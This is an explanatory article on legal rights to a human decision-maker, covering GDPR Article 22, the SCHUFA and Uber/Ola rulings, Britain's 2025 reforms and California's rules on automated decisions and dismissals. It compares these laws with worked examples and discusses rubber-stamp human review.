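# Does a legal right to a human decision-maker help or hinder safe AI adoption?

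## What a right to a human decision-maker is

A right to a human decision-maker is a legal right that stops organisations from letting software alone decide on a person's loan, job or benefit claim, or lets the person bring in a human afterwards. The best-known version is Article 22 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016), which governs how organisations use information about people. The United Kingdom replaced its own copy of Article 22 in February 2026, and California's rules on the subject apply from 1 January 2027.

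Suppose a bank in Germany uses a program to decide loan applications, and the program rejects one without any employee looking at the file. The applicant thinks the program relied on a debt that she paid off years ago. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, she can demand that the bank involve a person, explain to that person what she thinks is wrong, and contest the refusal. She has no right to the loan itself, and the bank may reach the same decision after reviewing her case.

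### Four legal forms

Lawmakers and courts have created four forms of this protection, which differ in when a human takes part and who must act for that to happen. People choose the data and design the program in every case, so a claim to a human decision is a claim about the stage at which a human takes part, as Huq argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020).

A *ban on solely automated decisions* forbids an organisation from making decisions about people without real human involvement. A bank that lets a program alone refuse a loan breaks the law, even if the refusal is correct and the applicant takes no action.

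An *opt-out to a human* leaves automation lawful but lets a person ask for their case to be decided another way. The bank must then keep a second process running for those who ask. An opt-out does little for someone who learns of the program only from the refusal letter, so the Californian rules require a business to give notice by the time it collects the data and to explain how it will decide the cases of people who opt out.

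Under *review on request*, a human reconsiders the program's refusal after the applicant asks. *Mandatory sign-off* requires a human to approve every decision of a given kind before it takes effect, whether or not anyone asks. American criminal law has something close to it. In the 2016 Loomis case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a computer-generated risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can safely remain in the community. Huq reads the ruling as requiring a human judge to take part.

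A ban with no exceptions would be much like mandatory sign-off, since the law would require a person to take part in every decision. Real bans have exceptions that allow automation to continue. For the people affected, the larger difference is that a ban or a sign-off rule protects applicants who have never heard of it, while an opt-out or review on request protects only those who know and care enough to ask.

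### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

France wrote the first rule of this kind into its data law of 1978. The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), barred courts from basing any decision that involved an assessment of human behaviour on an automated profile of the person. Administrators and private organisations could use such a profile as long as it was not the only basis for the decision. Another article gave everyone the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The law also created a national commission to enforce it, an early example of a data protection authority.

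Fewer than a handful of countries had a comparable provision before the EU adopted its Data Protection Directive in 1995, according to *Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000). The directive set results that each member state had to reach through its own statutes. France insisted on including a rule about automated decisions, according to *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022). That rule became Article 15, which followed the looser of the two French rules, the one for administrators and businesses. It covered decisions that had legal or significant effects and rested solely on automated processing intended to evaluate something personal, such as creditworthiness or performance at work.

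The European Commission, which drafted the directive, worried that large institutions would make decisions about people based only on their "data shadow", leaving them no influence over the outcome. It also worried that a computer's result has an "apparently objective and incontrovertible character", so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Researchers now call the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it automation bias. This second worry weakens the case for requiring a human decision-maker, because an official who defers to the computer is a doubtful safeguard for the applicant.

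In its weakest lawful form, the directive gave people rather little. Bygrave points out that it did not itself prohibit anything. A member state could comply by letting people object, and automated decisions could continue wherever nobody did. If someone objected, the organisation had to critically review the factors behind the decision, but it did not have to change them or add others. Bygrave also expected the rule to matter more in business than in government, at least in countries where administrative law already gave citizens broad rights of appeal against public bodies. In those countries, a person refused a benefit could often appeal already, while a customer refused a loan had no comparable right.

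The GDPR replaced the directive and has applied since May 2018. As a regulation, it binds organisations without the need for national statutes, and regulators can enforce it with heavy fines.

### What Article 22 gives a person

Article 22(1) gives people a right not to face decisions that rest "solely on automated processing". Such processing includes profiling, which means inferring a person's characteristics from data and treating them accordingly. The decision must change the person's legal position or affect them to a similar degree, as losing work or credit does. The directive also required the processing to evaluate something personal. Article 22(1) no longer states this condition, though Thouvenin and colleagues record a dispute over whether it survives. A decision that meets these tests with no real human involvement is a *solely automated decision*. How much human involvement takes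 a decision out of that category is a hard question, and much litigation has depended on the answer.

Article 22(3) covers decisions that are exempt from the first paragraph because a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented. For these decisions, the *controller*, the organisation responsible for using the data, must provide safeguards, including at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. Where legislation authorises the automated decision instead, that legislation must supply its own safeguards. Most people think of the power to call in a human when they speak of a right to a human decision, but in Article 22 it is only a fallback for cases where the main protection does not apply.

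Lawyers argued for years over whether that main protection is a ban or a right that people must exercise. Huq describes it as a broad opt-out. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* treats it as a ban, telling the public that such processing is lawful only under one of the exceptions. Thouvenin and colleagues found that most scholars also read it as a ban, as did one Austrian and two Dutch courts, though none of the courts explained why. One argument for a ban is that the European Parliament's draft gave a right to *object* to profiling and the final text dropped that verb, which may mean that the protection applies even if nobody objects. Thouvenin and colleagues nonetheless preferred to read Article 22(1) as a right that people must exercise, partly because of its purpose and partly because of how that reading would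 fit with the EU's planned AI law.

If Article 22(1) is read as a ban, a bank that automates outside the exceptions risks a fine even if no applicant suffers. If it is read as a right to be exercised, the bank may automate freely but must be able to decide without the program whenever an applicant insists. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in December 2023, ruling in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA that Article 22(1) is a ban in principle and applies without anyone having to invoke it.

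### The main laws compared

Britain has since moved away from that model. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with four new articles, 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* reports that the regulator describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now fully automate most decisions with significant effects, provided that it tells the people affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In effect Britain made the European fallback its ordinary protection. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, still follow the older approach and may be fully automated only under narrow conditions. The new rules do not apply to decisions taken before 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's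 Office (ICO), Britain's data protection authority, began consulting on matching guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March.

A separate part of the Act covers law enforcement, where telling a suspect about a decision could wreck an investigation. In such cases the authority may withhold the usual safeguards, but it must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement and without waiting to be asked. This resembles mandatory sign-off, except that a human reviews the decision after it is made.

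The California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) apply to businesses, so they exclude government bodies and many non-profit organisations. The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but their duties on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that a business must let people opt out of automation for significant decisions or instead offer an appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the result, subject to exceptions. Colorado's rewritten AI law, which replaces an earlier one that never took effect, also starts on 1 January 2027. It covers organisations of any size, including non-profits, and mainly requires notice, explanation and the correction of inaccurate data. Zweifel-Keegan judges that California goes further on human appeal.

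| Law | Form of the right | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU: *General Data Protection Regulation*, Article 22 | Ban with exceptions; review on request where the exception is contract or consent | May 2018 |
| UK: *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, general rules | Review on request; ban with exceptions for sensitive data | 5 February 2026 |
| UK: the same Act, law enforcement | Review on request, or human reconsideration without a request where secrecy is necessary; ban with exceptions for sensitive data | 5 February 2026 |
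| California: regulations of the California Privacy Protection Agency | Opt-out, or appeal to a human | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | Notice, explanation and correction of data; lighter than California on human appeal | 1 January 2027 |

### The right and the duty of oversight

A right to a human decision-maker belongs to a person and concerns one decision, whereas the general duty to keep AI under human oversight falls on organisations, concerns the system as a whole and applies whether or not anyone complains. The EU's AI Act, for example, places such a duty on providers and users of high-risk systems.

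An organisation can oversee a system well and review individual cases badly, or the reverse. Staff at the bank might check the lending program's refusal rate every day, with the power to switch the program off, and never open an applicant's file. That oversight would not help the woman with the repaid debt. Other staff might answer every complaint with care and never notice that the program marks down applicants from a whole district, because people there seldom complain.

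### Yardsticks for "help" and "hinder"

Judging whether the right helps or hinders safe adoption requires a comparison, usually with the same program without the right and sometimes with the human staff the program replaced. Five criteria matter in this comparison.

The first is the number of *errors made* by the program and people together. When a reviewer changes the program's result, which is called an override, the change may correct an error or introduce one, and the count should reflect both.

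*Errors corrected* come next. Huq retells a case from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil in which an automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, so she did not get federal housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into the result. A right to review would let people in Taylor's position demand that second look instead of depending on luck. But some errors never prompt a request. Bygrave imagines a bank's program that offers a customer a loan on terms that seem good, but would have offered more money on better terms if it had considered certain details of the customer's life. The customer is content and doesn't ask for a review, so a tally of successful reviews would miss the error.

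*Cost and delay* include the reviewer's time, the cost of running a second process for people who opt out, and the wait for an applicant who needs an answer this week. *Who bears the harm* that remains also matters. If corrections go mostly to people with the time and confidence to complain, the total number of errors can fall while the remaining errors mostly affect everyone else.

The last measure is whether useful systems are still adopted. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, it went back to human judgment, which found far fewer of them. No legal right required the change, and Article 22 does not cover decisions about pipes. Still, critics of the right fear this kind of outcome, in which people prefer a human decision, get one, and are worse off. But abandoning a system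 is not always a loss. If a bank drops a lending system because its reviewers keep finding the system wrong, the bank has adopted less AI, but its customers are safer.

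## When the law treats a decision as automated

The ban in Article 22 applies only to solely automated decisions, and the newer British and Californian protections have a similar threshold. Few organisations remove people from the process entirely. More often a program produces a score or recommendation and an employee acts on it, so a refused applicant's rights depend on what that employee did.

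In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court (the CJEU) held that Article 22(1) applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person.

### A decision with a significant effect

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly. It relied on recital 71 in the regulation's preamble, which gives as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

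Even a very simple program can make an automated decision in the legal sense. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) describes a 2019 Finnish case about Svea Ekonomi, a lender that automatically turned away credit applicants based on an age threshold. The Finnish data protection authority treated this as an automated decision. It said that a person's age is no indication of their solvency or willingness to pay, and it ordered the lender to explain the logic of its decisions to applicants.

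Legal effects, such as ending someone's benefit or cancelling their contract, are usually easy to recognise. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to identify. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national regulators, issued guidelines on them in 2017, which its successor, the European Data Protection Board, has endorsed. Under the guidelines, the relevant factors are how much a decision affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it excludes or discriminates against them. Losing a job or a loan easily qualifies, but most online advertising does not.

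Many small decisions can also add up to a large effect. A courier barely notices if a delivery app offers them one job fewer today, but the same thing every day for a year could end their livelihood. The legal scholars Binns and Veale have pointed out that when software profiles people in several stages, it is unclear which stage contains the decision and whether to measure each effect separately or the total. Mike argues for the total, so that missing out on a single task falls below the threshold, while a flag or a lower ranking that reduces someone's future chances can pass it. Mike relies on national rulings rather than a CJEU judgment, so a company could still contest this argument.

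### How a credit score became a decision

In the SCHUFA case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA places a person in a group with similar characteristics and uses that group's past behavior to calculate the probability that the person will repay. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and erase entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

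OQ complained to the data protection authority of the German state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

The Wiesbaden court had noticed that a person could be left without an explanation when two companies divided a decision between them. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA would not owe OQ an explanation of the logic behind her score. The bank might owe her one, but it could not provide it, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

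The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score as the decision. It read "decision" broadly enough to include a probability of repayment, and the calculation was plainly automated. The score had a significant effect because, the Wiesbaden court found, lenders drew "strongly" on it and a low score led a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judges said that treating the score as mere preparation for the bank's decision would create a risk of circumventing Article 22.

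The ruling depends heavily on that finding about what banks did, as a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) observed. The judges gave no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. The same score might count as a decision at a bank that refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off, but only as information at a bank that treats it as one factor among many. A scoring company's legal duties therefore depend on how banks use its scores, which it cannot fully control.

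The judgment establishes that a person at the end of the process does not necessarily take the earlier steps outside Article 22. Mike reads it as confirming that a human reviewer must genuinely evaluate a program's output, but the judges did not go that far. They never examined what the bank's employees did with OQ's file, because the automated step they were judging took place at SCHUFA. The passages Mike cites only restate the right to human intervention that applies when an organisation uses one of the exceptions.

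The judges gave only brief reasons for reading Article 22(1) as a ban rather than a right that people must invoke. The text uses the word "right", but Article 22(2) and recital 71 allow solely automated decisions only in listed cases, so all others are unlawful. The judges did not discuss the scholarly arguments for the opposite reading. Mike gives a practical argument for the Court's reading: if people had to find out about an automated decision and then object to it, the burden would fall hardest on those least able to cope with it.

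### What the human has to do

When an organisation both runs the program and employs the reviewer, the question is usually whether the reviewer played a real part in the decision. The starting point is the Working Party's 2017 guidelines, under which the reviewer must have the authority to change the result and the competence to judge it, and must consider all the relevant data. An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by inventing human involvement. If an employee routinely applies a program's results without any real influence on them, the decision is still solely automated.

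Each criterion addresses a different kind of failure. A junior clerk who sees that a refusal is wrong but must pass it on anyway lacks authority. A manager who is allowed to change any decision but does not know what a score of 43 means lacks competence. A trained credit officer with both authority and competence still cannot find the mistake if the officer sees the score but not the applicant's payment history.

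A Portuguese case from May 2021 depended on the competence of the human reviewers. A university planned to use exam software that monitored students through their webcams and scored how likely each was to have cheated. The university argued that the decision was not automated because professors would decide whether to investigate. The Portuguese data protection authority disagreed. As Mike reports, the university had given professors no guidance on interpreting the scores and no criteria for departing from them, so they would probably approve the software's results in most cases. The authority based its view only on the design of the process, before any professor had used the system.

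Spanish regulators have accepted human involvement as enough to keep decisions outside Article 22 in two cases. In January 2021 they excluded Caixabank's customer profiles because employees used their own judgment on credit and prices. They still fined the bank €6 million under other data protection rules, because it had not properly told customers about the profiles and had relied on invalid consent. In 2022 they cleared the dating app Grindr, whose employees looked at automated warnings before removing content or blocking accounts. Mike doubts that this reasoning would hold for a platform that moderates millions of items a day, where nobody has time to reach an independent view.

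Applicants rarely know how a company reached its decision, so it matters who has to prove that a person was involved. According to the legal scholar Sarra, whom Mike follows, the organisation must show that a person intervened in the individual decision in a way that would have changed the outcome, and general monitoring of the system is not enough. Taken literally, this standard would not count a reviewer who examined a file carefully and agreed with the program. It makes more sense to require proof that the reviewer could have reached a different result and had the information to do so.

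### The Uber and Ola rulings

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the idea of token involvement to dismissals in April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment. Drivers had brought linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its systems flagged them for fraud. The company said that a specialist risk team had investigated and that two employees had to agree to each closure. Amsterdam's district court had accepted this explanation in 2021.

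The appeal judges, however, found that human involvement in the decisions was little more than symbolic. The team worked remotely from Kraków, and the drivers had no chance to give their side before they lost their accounts. The decisions were therefore solely automated, and their effect was plainly significant because the drivers lost their income.

In the Ola case, the district court held that the company used a solely automated process to deduct money from drivers' earnings. The appeal court later ordered Ola to explain how it used two kinds of profile in its automated decisions: drivers' "fraud probability scores" and their earnings profiles.

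Requiring two employees to agree is a much weaker safeguard than it seems if both see the same fraud signal and neither hears from the driver, because each will tend to confirm what the other saw. A driver who appears to be cheating may have an innocent explanation that isn't in the company's data, such as a faulty phone that reported the wrong location.

### The British and Californian tests

In Britain, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. This test is in Article 22A, which the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* inserted. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not list what a reviewer must do, but ministers can declare by regulation that certain kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful.

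The instruction about profiling addresses part of the problem in SCHUFA, but in a different way. A bank that relies heavily on a score it bought has a weaker claim that its employees were meaningfully involved. But the definition does not make the score itself a decision, and CJEU judgments given after 2020 do not bind British courts. An applicant in Britain might therefore have these rights against the bank but not against the scoring company.

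California's privacy regulations define human involvement more precisely. They cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Under the test quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and have the authority to make or change the decision on that basis. These requirements are close to the EU regulators' list, but they are binding.

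An earlier draft by the CPPA, California's privacy regulator, would also have covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human decision. Its example was a business that uses spreadsheet formulas to choose which employees to dismiss. IAPP's *CPPA Board finalizes long-awaited ADMT, risk assessment rules* reports that the final regulations dropped this category and let people opt out only where the technology fully or substantially replaces the human. The final rules therefore exclude a score that strongly guides a qualified reviewer, which the draft would have covered.

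California's test thus depends on what the reviewer knows, does and may change, while the SCHUFA test depends on how often the result follows the score. The two can give different results. Suppose a program is right on 970 of 1,000 loan files. A perfect reviewer who studies every file will approve 970 results and override 30, while one who studies none will approve all 1,000. Both follow the program "in almost all cases", but only the second is rubber-stamping. A high rate of agreement alone is therefore weak evidence, though zero overrides in a thousand files is a reason to question the reviewer. California's test handles the careful reviewer better, but an outsider can check it only by finding out what the reviewer did.

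### California's rule on dismissals

California has added a separate law for the workplace. Its first attempt was the California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025), which supporters called the "No Robo Bosses Act". SB 7 would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss workers, or to cut off the accounts of contractors such as drivers. An employer that relied *primarily* on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to examine the output and "compile and review other information" relevant to the decision, if there was any. Employers would also have had broad duties to tell workers and job applicants that such systems were in use.

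Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). HR Dive reported that Newsom shared the bill author's concern but objected that SB 7 imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools. He also thought its restrictions were too broad and might take away a useful way of rewarding good employees.

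Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 947, on 30 September 2026 (California Federation of Labor Unions, 2026), and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. The final text (CalMatters, *SB 947*, 2026) forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system for a disciplinary or termination decision. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. If the human cannot do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for that decision.

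Accounts of the law tend to make the human's task sound more demanding than it is. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes a human who corroborates with "relevant supporting information". *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), a note by the law firm CDF Labor Law, tells employers that a manager will need to review evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews. The statute allows the human to use the data that the system collected or used, *or* other relevant information, and lists evaluations and interviews only as examples of that other information.

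The difference between SB 7 and SB 947 matters when the data is wrong. Suppose a warehouse program recommends dismissing a worker whose scanner recorded 60 items an hour when the target was 100. A manager opens the scanner log, sees 60 items an hour, and confirms the recommendation. But the scanner was broken for half of each shift, and the worker's supervisor would have told the manager so if asked. Under SB 7 the manager would have had to gather other relevant information if there was any. Under SB 947 checking the log may be enough, although a manager who knew about the broken scanner could not honestly call the output accurate.

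SB 947 is stricter in other ways. It bars employers from using an output that the reviewer could not confirm, which SB 7 did not. Under SB 947, once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must also prove either that it did not primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. The bill does not define "primarily", so much will depend on how courts and the state's Labor Commissioner interpret it.

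The law also applies more widely than the privacy regulations in one respect, because its definition of an automated system includes tools that assist human judgment as well as those that replace it. An employer therefore can't avoid the law by adding a qualified reviewer, since the law regulates the reviewer's work. The employee gets no right to a second review, but the employer must give written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a human corroborated the output, name a contact, and describe the employee's data on request. SB 947 is thus closest to mandatory sign-off, with an added duty to check the output.

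Lawmakers removed several groups and remedies from the bill before it passed. Earlier versions covered independent contractors. Uber and Lyft opposed this because California already had separate rules on drivers' appeals and on bargaining over deactivations. The final law covers only employees, so a driver working as an independent contractor could not use it to challenge a decision like the ones in Amsterdam. Lawmakers also deleted workers' right to sue. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 for each violation. A union agreement can waive the law if it gives workers protection from algorithmic management.

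### Quasi-automation

When a law applies only to decisions made without a human, an organisation can try to avoid the law by adding one. In *Liable, but Not in Control?* (2019), the researcher Ben Wagner named this arrangement *quasi-automation*, in which people serve as a basic rubber stamp in an otherwise completely automated system. Wagner studied self-driving cars, border searches based on airline passenger records, and social media moderation. In each case, a person is formally part of the process, but it is doubtful how much control that person has.

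Wagner argues that laws tend to regulate either human or machine decisions, and a rubber-stamped decision fits neither category well. The rules on automation do not apply because a human took part, but the rules for human decisions are written for cases that a person has actually weighed. Wagner proposed that the law consider whether reviewers have what they need to exercise real judgment, such as enough time and suitable qualifications.

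A nominal human reviewer does not count under the EU guidelines, the Amsterdam rulings or the Californian definition, but businesses still have an incentive to make human involvement look real. The National Law Review tells them that with sufficient human involvement they can use these technologies without triggering California's definition, and so avoid "burdensome compliance activities". That is sound advice if the involvement is real, but real involvement costs much more than the appearance of it, and the two look alike from the outside. An applicant whose refusal letter mentions a review by "our team" cannot tell from it whether the review took ten minutes or two seconds.

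Quasi-automation can therefore leave people worse off than open automation. Someone who receives an openly automated refusal in Britain can ask for human intervention. If the company says a human already took part, the applicant must first dispute that claim, usually without the records needed to settle it. Rules that make the organisation prove what its reviewer did reduce this disadvantage, as do rules like SB 947 that apply whether or not a human takes part.

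### One job application under each law

Suppose a warehouse company receives 2,000 applications for 40 jobs. A program scores each one and recommends rejecting the lowest 1,800. A recruiter sees a list of names and scores and approves all 1,800 rejections in 90 minutes, about three seconds each. She may change any result, but nobody has explained the scores to her, and the CVs are in another system. One of the rejected applicants is an experienced forklift driver whose CV the program misread.

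Under Article 22 the rejection is a decision with a significant effect, since recital 71 gives online recruitment as an example. The recruiter has authority but lacks both the competence and the data, so the decision is solely automated and unlawful unless an exception applies. The company's interviews with the 200 remaining applicants do not change this, because no human considered the driver. British law probably classifies the decision the same way, but it allows the company to automate as long as it informs the driver and provides human intervention on request. In California the recruiter meets only the authority part of the test, so the privacy regulations apply from January 2027 if the company is large enough to be covered. They give the driver an opt-out or a human appeal unless an exception applies. SB 947 does not help the driver because it does not cover hiring.

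Now suppose the company trains the recruiter, gives her the CVs and allows three minutes for each rejection. The work takes 90 hours instead of 90 minutes, and she finds the forklift driver's CV and saves the application from rejection. The process now falls outside California's regulations and probably outside the British definition. It is probably outside Article 22 of EU law too, although a rejected applicant could cite SCHUFA if nearly every low score still ended in rejection. That argument is stronger if an outside vendor calculated the scores, because the applicant might then get an explanation from neither the vendor nor the employer, which was the problem that concerned the judges in OQ's case.

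| Law | What the human must do | Approval in three seconds | Three-minute review with the CV |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: Article 22 GDPR | Have authority and competence, and consider the relevant data | Solely automated; banned unless an exception applies | Probably outside the ban, unless the score still determines the result |
| UK: Article 22A | Be meaningfully involved, taking account of the extent of profiling | Solely automated; allowed with safeguards | Probably outside the rules |
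| California: privacy regulations | Understand the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision | Covered; opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | Outside the rules |
| California: SB 947 | Corroborate the output with the system's own data or other information | Not covered, because it concerns hiring | Not covered, because it concerns hiring |

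If the company hires the forklift driver and a program later recommends dismissal for slow work, SB 947 applies from July 2027, no matter how carefully the reviewer checks the recommendation. The company would have to get a human to corroborate it and tell the driver in writing that it had relied primarily on the program.

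## Exceptions to the right and attempts to narrow it

EU law sometimes allows a bank to let a program refuse loans with no real human involvement. Article 22(2) of the GDPR lifts the general ban on such decisions if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if legislation authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the regulation's preamble, organisations should keep the risk of errors low, but Article 22(2) does not require the program to be good, so a careless program can qualify as easily as an excellent one. A useful question about each exception, and each recent attempt to widen one, is therefore whether it allows safer automation or only cheaper automation.

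### The contract exception

This exception applies when a solely automated decision is "necessary for entering into, or performance of, a contract", so its scope depends largely on how "necessary" is interpreted. The Article 29 Working Party's 2017 guidelines give the example of a popular employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for a post. The employer may find it impossible in practice to identify suitable candidates without first using a program to remove irrelevant applications. The regulators accepted that automation may be necessary in such a case.

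A recruiter who spends three minutes on each application could read 2,000 in 100 hours, so a company with that many would struggle to argue that a program is necessary. Reading 30,000 would take one recruiter 1,500 hours, most of a working year, but ten recruiters could finish in about four weeks. An employer that uses a program for that many does so because ten recruiters cost too much, and it doesn't have to show that the program finds good candidates as reliably as they would.

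Under the guidelines, automation is not necessary if the organisation has an effective and less intrusive way to reach the same goal. The CJEU also read "necessary" strictly in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), which concerned a related rule on using personal data to perform contracts. It held that the use of data must be objectively indispensable to the contract's main purpose, with no workable, less intrusive alternative.

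Most lenders would fail that test, since employees decided on loans long before programs did. A lender that offers credit at a shop checkout has a better argument, because no employee can study a file in the ten seconds a customer will wait. But the lender created the need for a program by choosing to sell instant loans. If courts accept its argument, a company can make automation necessary by the way it designs its product.

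### Authorising laws and consent

Exceptions made by legislation leave the most room for safety, because a legislature can set conditions that suit the task. Germany's tax code, for example, lets tax offices issue assessments entirely by computer unless something in the case calls for an official. Taxpayers who think their situation is unusual can explain it in a text field in the electronic return, and an official must then review the case before the assessment is issued. This gives taxpayers human attention without having to contest the decision afterwards.

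Germany's federal data protection law has a similar rule for insurance. An insurer may decide a claim automatically if it grants the request in full, which saves money without hurting the claimant. It may also automate decisions that apply binding fee scales for medical treatment. If it refuses any part of such a claim, the claimant can require it to involve a human.

Other legislatures may take less care. Article 22(2) requires an authorising law to contain "suitable measures" to protect people but leaves the details open. Under the preamble, lawmakers may allow automated decisions in areas such as fraud and tax evasion, where a false accusation can do great damage. Courts can also question whether a statute authorises automated decisions at all. In the SCHUFA case, the Wiesbaden court doubted that Germany's provision on credit scoring met the conditions, and the CJEU left it to that court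 to check.

Whether explicit consent is valid depends heavily on the person's bargaining position. Under the GDPR, consent must be free, and it is not free if refusing would harm the person. A jobseeker who learns that a program assesses every applicant must either consent or give up the chance of the job. A tenant who can find only one affordable flat faces much the same choice. Consent of this kind is probably invalid, but the organisation has a record of it and will usually rely on that record until somebody complains.

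Consent works better if the bank offers a real alternative, such as a decision by the program now or by an employee within two days, on the same terms. If the employee needs three weeks and the applicant's rent is due on Friday, the applicant mostly has a choice in name only. Even a free choice is little evidence of safety unless the applicant knows how often each route goes wrong. Someone who knew that the program refuses two good applicants in 100 and employees refuse five might sensibly prefer the program. No article of the GDPR expressly requires the bank to publish such figures.

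Article 22(4) limits all three exceptions. A solely automated decision may not use sensitive data, such as information about health, religion, ethnic origin or sexual orientation, unless the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. The organisation must also have suitable safeguards. A life insurer that wants a program to set premiums from medical records therefore cannot rely on the contract exception alone. Unless a law permits this use, the insurer needs explicit consent, which is weakest when the customer needs the insurance, for example to get a mortgage.

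### Britain's permission with safeguards

Before February 2026, a British organisation could make a solely automated decision only if one of the same three exceptions applied. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* removed that requirement for most decisions. An organisation still needs one of the general legal grounds for using personal data, but it can now rely on its "legitimate interests" if it weighs them against those of the people affected. In the EU, legitimate interests alone do not justify a solely automated decision with significant effects.

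The change matters most where none of the old exceptions fits. For example, a delivery company might want a program to end couriers' contracts when their ratings fall. In the EU, it would have to argue that automated dismissal is necessary for the contract, which is hard when a manager could make the same decision. A British company can go ahead once it has done the weighing and put the safeguards in place. The gap is smaller for an ordinary loan, because an EU bank that qualifies under the contract exception owes the applicant much the same safeguards as a British one.

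Article 22C lists those safeguards, including human intervention on request. None of them suspends the decision while a request is pending, so a courier who asks for a human may have no work until the request is answered. Under Article 22D, ministers can make regulations about these safeguards and about which effects count as similarly significant, so the rules can change without a new Act.

Article 22B keeps tighter limits on sensitive data. A solely automated decision that relies even partly on such data is lawful if the person has explicitly consented. Without that consent, the decision must be necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law, and the use of the data must serve a substantial public interest. One field about a disability can therefore bring a whole loan decision under the stricter rules, which gives lenders a reason to delete such fields. Deletion does not guarantee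 fairness, because a program can still infer illness from a long gap in earnings, and a lender that no longer holds health data will find this harder to notice.

British law now has a list of "recognised" legitimate interests, such as preventing crime, which an organisation can rely on without weighing them against the interests of the people affected. Article 22B also bars organisations from relying on this list to take significant decisions about people by automation alone.

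Under the reform, a lender whose program makes fewer mistakes than its staff no longer has to argue that automation is "necessary" or rely on doubtful consent. The same is true of a lender whose program makes more mistakes but costs less. General duties on fairness and accurate data still apply, but the new articles don't require either lender to compare its program with the people it replaces.

### The Digital Omnibus

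The EU is considering a more limited change. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other data laws. It would keep all three exceptions in Article 22 but change the opening of the article and the test for the contract exception. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, has since produced several drafts of its own.

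| | GDPR in force | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Council draft, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening rule | A person has the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision | An organisation may take such a decision only where an exception applies | A person has the right not to be subject to such a decision |
| Does the contract exception fail because a human could decide? | No express rule; under the regulators' guidelines it fails if an effective, less intrusive alternative exists | No, according to the article itself | No, according to the preamble only |

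The new opening drew much of the criticism. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, argued in *Beyond Simplification* that the proposal would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions, weakening the article as a safeguard. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austria's Chamber of Labour in Brussels, also objected that the Commission wanted to move away from the general ban.

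Logically, "forbidden unless an exception applies" and "allowed only if an exception applies" rule out the same decisions. The Commission's wording would even have made clear in the article itself that the limits apply without anyone having to object, a point the CJEU had to settle in the SCHUFA case. But courts and companies might read borderline cases differently under the two wordings. Judges usually interpret exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and they might interpret conditions on a permission more generously. People also lose something if the law no longer describes the protection as their right.

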